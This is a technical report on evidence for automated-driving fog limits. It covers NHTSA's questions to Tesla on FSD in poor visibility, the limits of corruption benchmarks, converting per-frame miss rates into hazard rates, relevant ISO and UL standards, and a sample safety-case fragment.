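The inquiry also covers the company's advertising. The letter quotes a post in which Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a video about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, and a Tesla post saying that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asked whether each statement matches what the system was designed to do and what it has done in tests or on the road. If a developer's ODD excludes dense fog, even one marketing statement that implies otherwise can weaken its case.

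### Why the letter is not a general standard

NHTSA's letter sets no pass/fail thresholds, such as how far a camera must see in smoke or how soon an alert must come. The penalties it mentions, up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations, are for failing to answer the letter properly.

The questions are also specific to one investigation. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the central issue is whether the driver gets a warning in time. For a robotaxi, it would be whether the vehicle slows down or stops by itself. NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", noting that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may deal with darkness. A developer who used the letter as a template would therefore have detailed evidence on smoke but perhaps none on driving in rain at night.

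NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so the answers alone will not be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog or glare.

Still, the letter is the most detailed public list of what a regulator wants to know after a vehicle crashes in poor visibility. A company that can answer it for each software version before launch will have much of what an approval authority needs.

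### A checklist for one fog limit

The following checklist is for a Level 3 car that may drive at up to 130 km/h when visibility is at least 400 metres. It combines binding rules, a voluntary standard, draft guidance and the questions to Tesla, so no single regulator requires all of it.

| Evidence | What it should contain for this limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the limit | MOR in metres, the averaging period and the top speed | UN framework, as described by Sidley, for the weather entry; ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 for the form |
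| Combinations | Separate limits, or reasons for having none, for fog at night, on wet roads and with low sun | WMG's proposal for the UN guidance |
| Trigger analysis | The steps by which fog leads to late braking, and the remedy for each | ISO 21448, Clauses 7 and 8 |
| Detection and classification distances | Results at several measured visibilities for a van, a grey car and a pedestrian, with the number of runs | Request 8 of the letter from NHTSA |
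| Response to lost range | The speed the car chooses at each visibility, and when it refuses to activate | UN Regulation No. 157 |
| Timing of the monitor | Seconds from the fog coming into view to recognition, alert and handover | Request 7 of the same letter |
| Errors of the monitor | Missed fog and false alarms, recalculated for normal driving, and known conditions it cannot recognise | Requests 7 and 15 of the same letter |
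| Fallback tests | Stops in fog with no response from the driver, and the reason for the number of tests | SAE's and the Commission's proposals for the UN guidance |
| Simulation record | The range of visibility, objects and light for which the model is accurate enough | June 2026 proposal for Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Residual risk | The tolerable rate of late braking in fog, and the exposure that supports the claim | ISO 21448, Clauses 6 and 9 |
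| Monitoring in service | ODD exits, late detections and the distance driven in fog | UN framework, as reported by UN News, for monitoring in general; the distance in fog is needed to calculate a rate |
| Record of changes | What each update did to detection and alerts in fog, and why the company made it | Requests 11 and 14 of the letter to Tesla |
| Public statements | Manuals and advertisements that agree with the 400-metre limit | Requests 12 and 18 of the letter to Tesla |

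## Deciding what a corruption benchmark result can prove

A developer assembling evidence for a fog limit will probably already have corruption scores for the car's detector. Whether those scores belong in the evidence depends on what the developer is claiming. A poor score in synthetic fog is a good reason to test the car in real fog, but even a high score is weak support for letting customers drive in fog.

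### Five claims a developer might make

| Claim | Does a score support it? | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Fog is a likely trigger | Yes, if the score falls sharply | A test that shows hazardous behaviour by the whole car |
| Version B is no worse than version A | Partly, for the corruptions tested | A margin set in advance, and a comparison in real weather |
| The monitor reacts to degradation | Partly | Real fog, alert times, and false alarms in ordinary driving |
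| The fog limit is right | No | Detection distances at measured visibilities |
| The hazard rate is acceptable | No | How often the car meets obstacles in fog, and how often it then fails |

Benchmarks are most useful in the search for triggers, where a false lead wastes only a few days. If a detector loses half its score in synthetic fog, for example, the team tests it in real fog. But a good score doesn't rule out a condition as a trigger, because the standard corruptions are a poor guide to real fog and leave out low sun. Agnihotri and colleagues, however, would rely on synthetic images.

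A benchmark is useful for comparing two versions because both process exactly the same images. Suppose version A misses a car in 200 of 2,000 foggy images and version B in 190. B finds the car in 70 images where A missed it, but misses it in 60 where A found it. The miss rate has changed by −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +0.6 if the images are independent. A team that had decided to tolerate an increase of up to 1 point could accept B on this test. It should still check whether the 60 new misses have something in common, such as all being grey cars.

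Even then, a model can score better on the benchmark but perform worse in real weather, as Michaelis and colleagues found. A team therefore has good reason to hold back a version whose score falls, but needs more evidence than a higher score before releasing one.

A team can also use synthetic fog to check a monitor without a road test. If dense synthetic fog triggers no alarm, the team has found a problem. An alarm is weaker evidence that the monitor works in real fog, because the monitor may be reacting to an artifact of the synthetic fog, especially if the developer trained it on the same kind. Single images also can't show how long the monitor takes to react.

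Priyadershi and Frtunikj make the boldest use of corruption results to set a limit. They would include their noise limit in the operational design domain under Clause 5 of ISO 21448 and treat the noise level at which errors become too large as a triggering condition under Clause 7. The noise limit and severity figure would together form an acceptance criterion under Clause 6 and support the release decision under Clause 12.

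The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and its 15% error budget as "reasonable but arbitrary", and it doesn't derive a tolerable severity from a level of risk to the public. An operator also can't use a forecast or a visibility sensor to check whether today's fog is within a noise limit.

### From missed frames to a hazard rate

Suppose a detector misses a stopped car in 10% of foggy frames, and the automated car brakes too late if there are ten misses in a row just before the braking point. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the detector instead misses some cars in every frame and the rest in none, the probability is one in ten.

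The truth probably lies between these extremes. For example, the detector might miss 5% of cars, perhaps the grey ones, in 90% of frames and the rest in about 6%, which still averages about 10%. The next table uses the earlier assumption that the car meets a stationary obstacle once every 10,000 km in fog.

| Misses | Ten in a row | Late braking in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion | Once per 100 trillion km |
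| Concentrated on 5% of cars | 1.7% | Once per 570,000 km |
| Fully coincident | 10% | Once per 100,000 km |

If the limit is one case of late braking per million km, the first detector is far better than it needs to be, and the last causes late braking ten times as often as the limit allows. A benchmark of single images would give all three the same miss rate.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (*The missing link*, 2021) call the missing step a linking expression, a formula that converts single-frame error rates into the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. Their safety-case template multiplies three probabilities: that the car is in a scenario where an error could be dangerous, that perception then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and that the sequence ends in a crash. The template treats the error probability separately for different conditions, such as weather and light,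 because each condition may need its own linking expression.

They treat errors caused by precipitation as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by a reflective car body, which stays in view. Assuming independence is reasonable for falling raindrops, but a droplet on the lens or a bank of fog persists across frames, much like the car body.

Two other studies illustrate why sequences matter. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), an example tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate helped prevent collisions only up to a rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect.

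The benchmark's mix of fog severities causes a second error when it differs from the mix on the road. Suppose the miss rate is 5%, 10% and 45% at low, medium and high severity. The benchmark weights the three equally, so its average is 20%. If 80% of the fog on the road is low severity, 15% medium and 5% high, the average miss rate is about 8%. If the shares are instead 20%, 30% and 50%, it is over 26%.

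*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) argues that robustness results can support a failure rate. It proposes a reliability model for classifiers that combines such results with an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in use. A profile would correct the mix of fog in this example, but the corrected figure would still be a miss rate per frame, so the developer would still need a linking expression.

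Many misses are also harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates from recorded motorway traffic that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can become vehicle failures. The calculation assumes that misses do not depend on speed, which holds only while the sensors' range is longer than the safety distance. In fog the range may be shorter than that, so a developer may not be able to estimate the failure rate by multiplying the miss rate by 0.2.

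Sampling adds further uncertainty. With the formula that Salay and colleagues use, a 10% miss rate in 1,000 independent frames has a 99% upper bound of about 12%. If the frames come from only 50 drives and the frames within each drive are nearly identical, the bound is closer to 21%.

In the risk formula from Putze and colleagues, a benchmark helps estimate only P(B given T), the probability of hazardous behaviour once the trigger is present. The other factors must come from road data, staged encounters and crash statistics.

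### What the standards ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that use AI. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-changing, for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk, so the document focuses on principles for building a safety argument specific to each project.

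Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists requirements that a benchmark score alone would not meet. Every test case for a component needs pass/fail criteria. The developer must test the integrated system as well as its parts, and must report any conditions in which the AI does not fully meet its safety requirements.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests robustness testing, but finds the document's solutions incomplete for language models in vehicles. A corruption benchmark is one form of robustness test. In a worked example for BSI, Hawkins uses synthetic haze to test a stop-sign detector that must keep a mean average precision of at least 0.9 in various kinds of weather and light. The chosen model meets this requirement up to a haze level of "0.5", and this result becomes evidence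 in the safety argument.

The example also shows that such evidence can easily fall short. The haze level does not correspond to a visibility in metres. The detector is meant to be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting signs in fog, but the haze test involves no human drivers. Another requirement is to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. If each sign appeared in the same number of frames, a detector could meet this requirement while missing one sign in 20 in every frame. Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that a developer would repeat, and notes that a later pass might restrict the system to a certain level of fog.

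*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. No one has done this for Level 3 systems. Without that conversion, a developer can't justify a pass mark of 0.9 rather than 0.8 or 0.99.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), known as ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole driving system and its safety case. An annex gives guidance, not requirements, on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Its examples of validation include computing collision rates, which a detector's score alone cannot provide. In December 2025 ISO marked this specification for revision, and in February 2026 it did the same for ISO/PAS 8800, so the contents of both may change.

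UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, it sets criteria for the argument but does not prescribe its form, and it requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that the voting draft of UL 4600 called for at least the rates of missed and false detections but prescribed no particular perception tests.

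The 2023 edition of UL 4600 covers the effects of biased test data and inaccurate simulation models, so a developer who relies on synthetic fog has to address its errors. Under UL (2023), excluding a condition from the operational design domain does not remove it from the safety case. If the domain excludes snow, the developer must still argue that the vehicle can stop safely in unforecast snow and that such stops will be rare enough.

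A draft standard for neural networks in general is more explicit about corruptions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) gives as examples adding random noise to a dataset and varying the light for a camera system. Developers would have to justify their thresholds. They would also have to test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as each one separately where possible, so a benchmark that applies only one corruption at a time would not be enough.

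Regulators may accept corruption results as supporting material, but they mainly ask about the vehicle, as NHTSA did with Tesla. Under the UN framework, synthetic fog would probably count as simulation, so the credibility criteria would apply to it.

### The case for benchmarks and its limits

The best argument for corruption benchmarks is that they cover more conditions, earlier, than any other method. A computer that processes 100 images a second could run a detector on all 7,481 images from Li and colleagues, in all 4,201 combinations of weather and light, in less than four days, whereas collecting data in natural fog takes years. A developer can also run a benchmark before the car exists, without putting anyone at risk, and can repeat it exactly for the next version, which isn't possible with staged fog.

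Some developers have few alternatives to corruption testing. Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that a company that buys a driving model from a supplier may be unable to inspect or retrain it, but can still test how it responds to altered images. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists new types of evidence that safety cases for learned components need, including robustness evaluations, data quality assessments, and performance in diverse conditions.

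These advantages justify running benchmarks often, but they do not make the results representative. All 4,201 combinations share the same traffic and the same model of fog. If that model makes cars visible 15% too far away, the error affects every foggy image, and adding more images will reduce random error without correcting this bias. The benchmark also covers fewer rare conditions than it seems to, because it contains only those that someone has thought of and programmed. For example, sunlight reflected from a wet road will be missing unless a developer has already identified it as a danger.

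*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* explains that benchmarks usually rank algorithms rather than test whether an algorithm is safe enough. It cites an analysis of a detection contest whose ranking would have changed considerably if entries had been scored by how their errors affected the car's planned path.

### Building a benchmark for a safety case

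Suppose a developer wants evidence for the 400-metre fog limit in the checklist. The fog model gives a detection distance of 277 metres for the easily visible van, but only 92 metres for a grey car on a grey road. The 10% margin from the simulation example reduces that to 83 metres. The automated car needs 181 metres to stop from 130 km/h, so its camera alone cannot justify that speed. It needs 73 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so the developer lowers the top speed in such fog to 80 km/h.

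For fog, the benchmark's severity levels should then be visibilities, such as 800, 400 and 200 metres. The software that adds the fog needs the distance to each part of the image. At a visibility (MOR) of 400 metres, an object 83 metres away keeps 54% of its contrast, while one at 200 metres keeps 22%. For rain, the levels should state the drop sizes as well as the rate in mm/h.

The next step is to compare synthetic fog with real fog in the same scene. The team parks the car in front of targets at known distances and records them in clear air, then again in natural fog while measuring the visibility. It adds synthetic fog to the clear recording to match the measured visibility, then runs the detector on the synthetic and natural fog recordings. Because the camera and targets are the same in both, differences in traffic or equipment cannot explain a gap between the results. The team should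 decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and check it on new measurements.

The benchmark should use sequences in which the car approaches an obstacle, with fog and droplets that persist from frame to frame. At 80 km/h and ten frames a second, the car travels 2.2 metres between frames. Its detection distance of 83 metres is about 10 metres longer than its stopping distance of 73, so it can miss the grey car in four successive frames and still stop in time, but not in five. The developer can use this limit as a pass mark because, unlike an average precision of 0.9, it is based on the car's ability to stop.

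A recorded sequence cannot show what the camera would see after the car brakes. For that, the team needs a closed-loop test, in which a simulator changes the car's speed and position in response to each detection or miss. The team then counts the late stops. The simulator must also use the right grip for the road surface.

The team should report results separately for day and night, wet and dry roads, and each type of obstacle.

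Such a benchmark is slower and more expensive than the usual kind because it requires some recordings in natural fog. The team can reuse the paired recordings to check each new detector, but must make new recordings for a new camera.

### A safety-case fragment for one fog limit

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes safety cases built from claims, arguments and evidence, and recommends that developers look for defeaters, or reasons a claim might be false. The following fragment uses that approach with illustrative values. It covers only stopped vehicles, so pedestrians and fallen cargo would need their own claims.

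The main claim is that the car brakes too late for a stopped vehicle at most once per million km driven in fog, by day, on a dry motorway, at speeds up to 80 km/h and with a meteorological optical range (MOR) of at least 400 metres.

The argument is that the car meets a stopped vehicle in fog at most once per 10,000 km and brakes too late in at most 1% of those encounters. The other claims are about how the team chose its tests and what happens when visibility falls below the limit or the software changes.

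| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Role of the benchmark | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has tested the vehicles that are hardest to detect in fog | Trigger analysis and records from real driving | Suggests which vehicles to test first | A vehicle with a good score goes undetected in real fog |
| The car detects a grey car at least 83 metres away | Repeated runs in fog of measured visibility | Estimates results between the measured visibilities | Synthetic fog overstates the distance by more than the margin |
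| Stopped vehicles in fog are rare enough | Road data from the places where the car will operate | None | Customers drive in places with more queues in fog |
| The car brakes too late in at most 1% of encounters | 368 staged encounters without a late stop | None | Staged fog differs from natural fog |
| The car responds in time when visibility falls below 400 metres | Timed alerts and fallback tests in real fog, and false alarms in ordinary driving | Checks that each software version still raises an alarm | Patchy fog arrives faster than the monitor reacts |
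| Software updates do not make the car worse in fog | Replayed recordings, and new staged tests where needed | Rejects worse versions early | The score rises but real performance falls |

Every claim in this table would still have its main evidence without the benchmark. But if the benchmark had not shown early on that the detector misses grey cars in fog, the team might have tested only the van and approved a top speed of 130 km/h.
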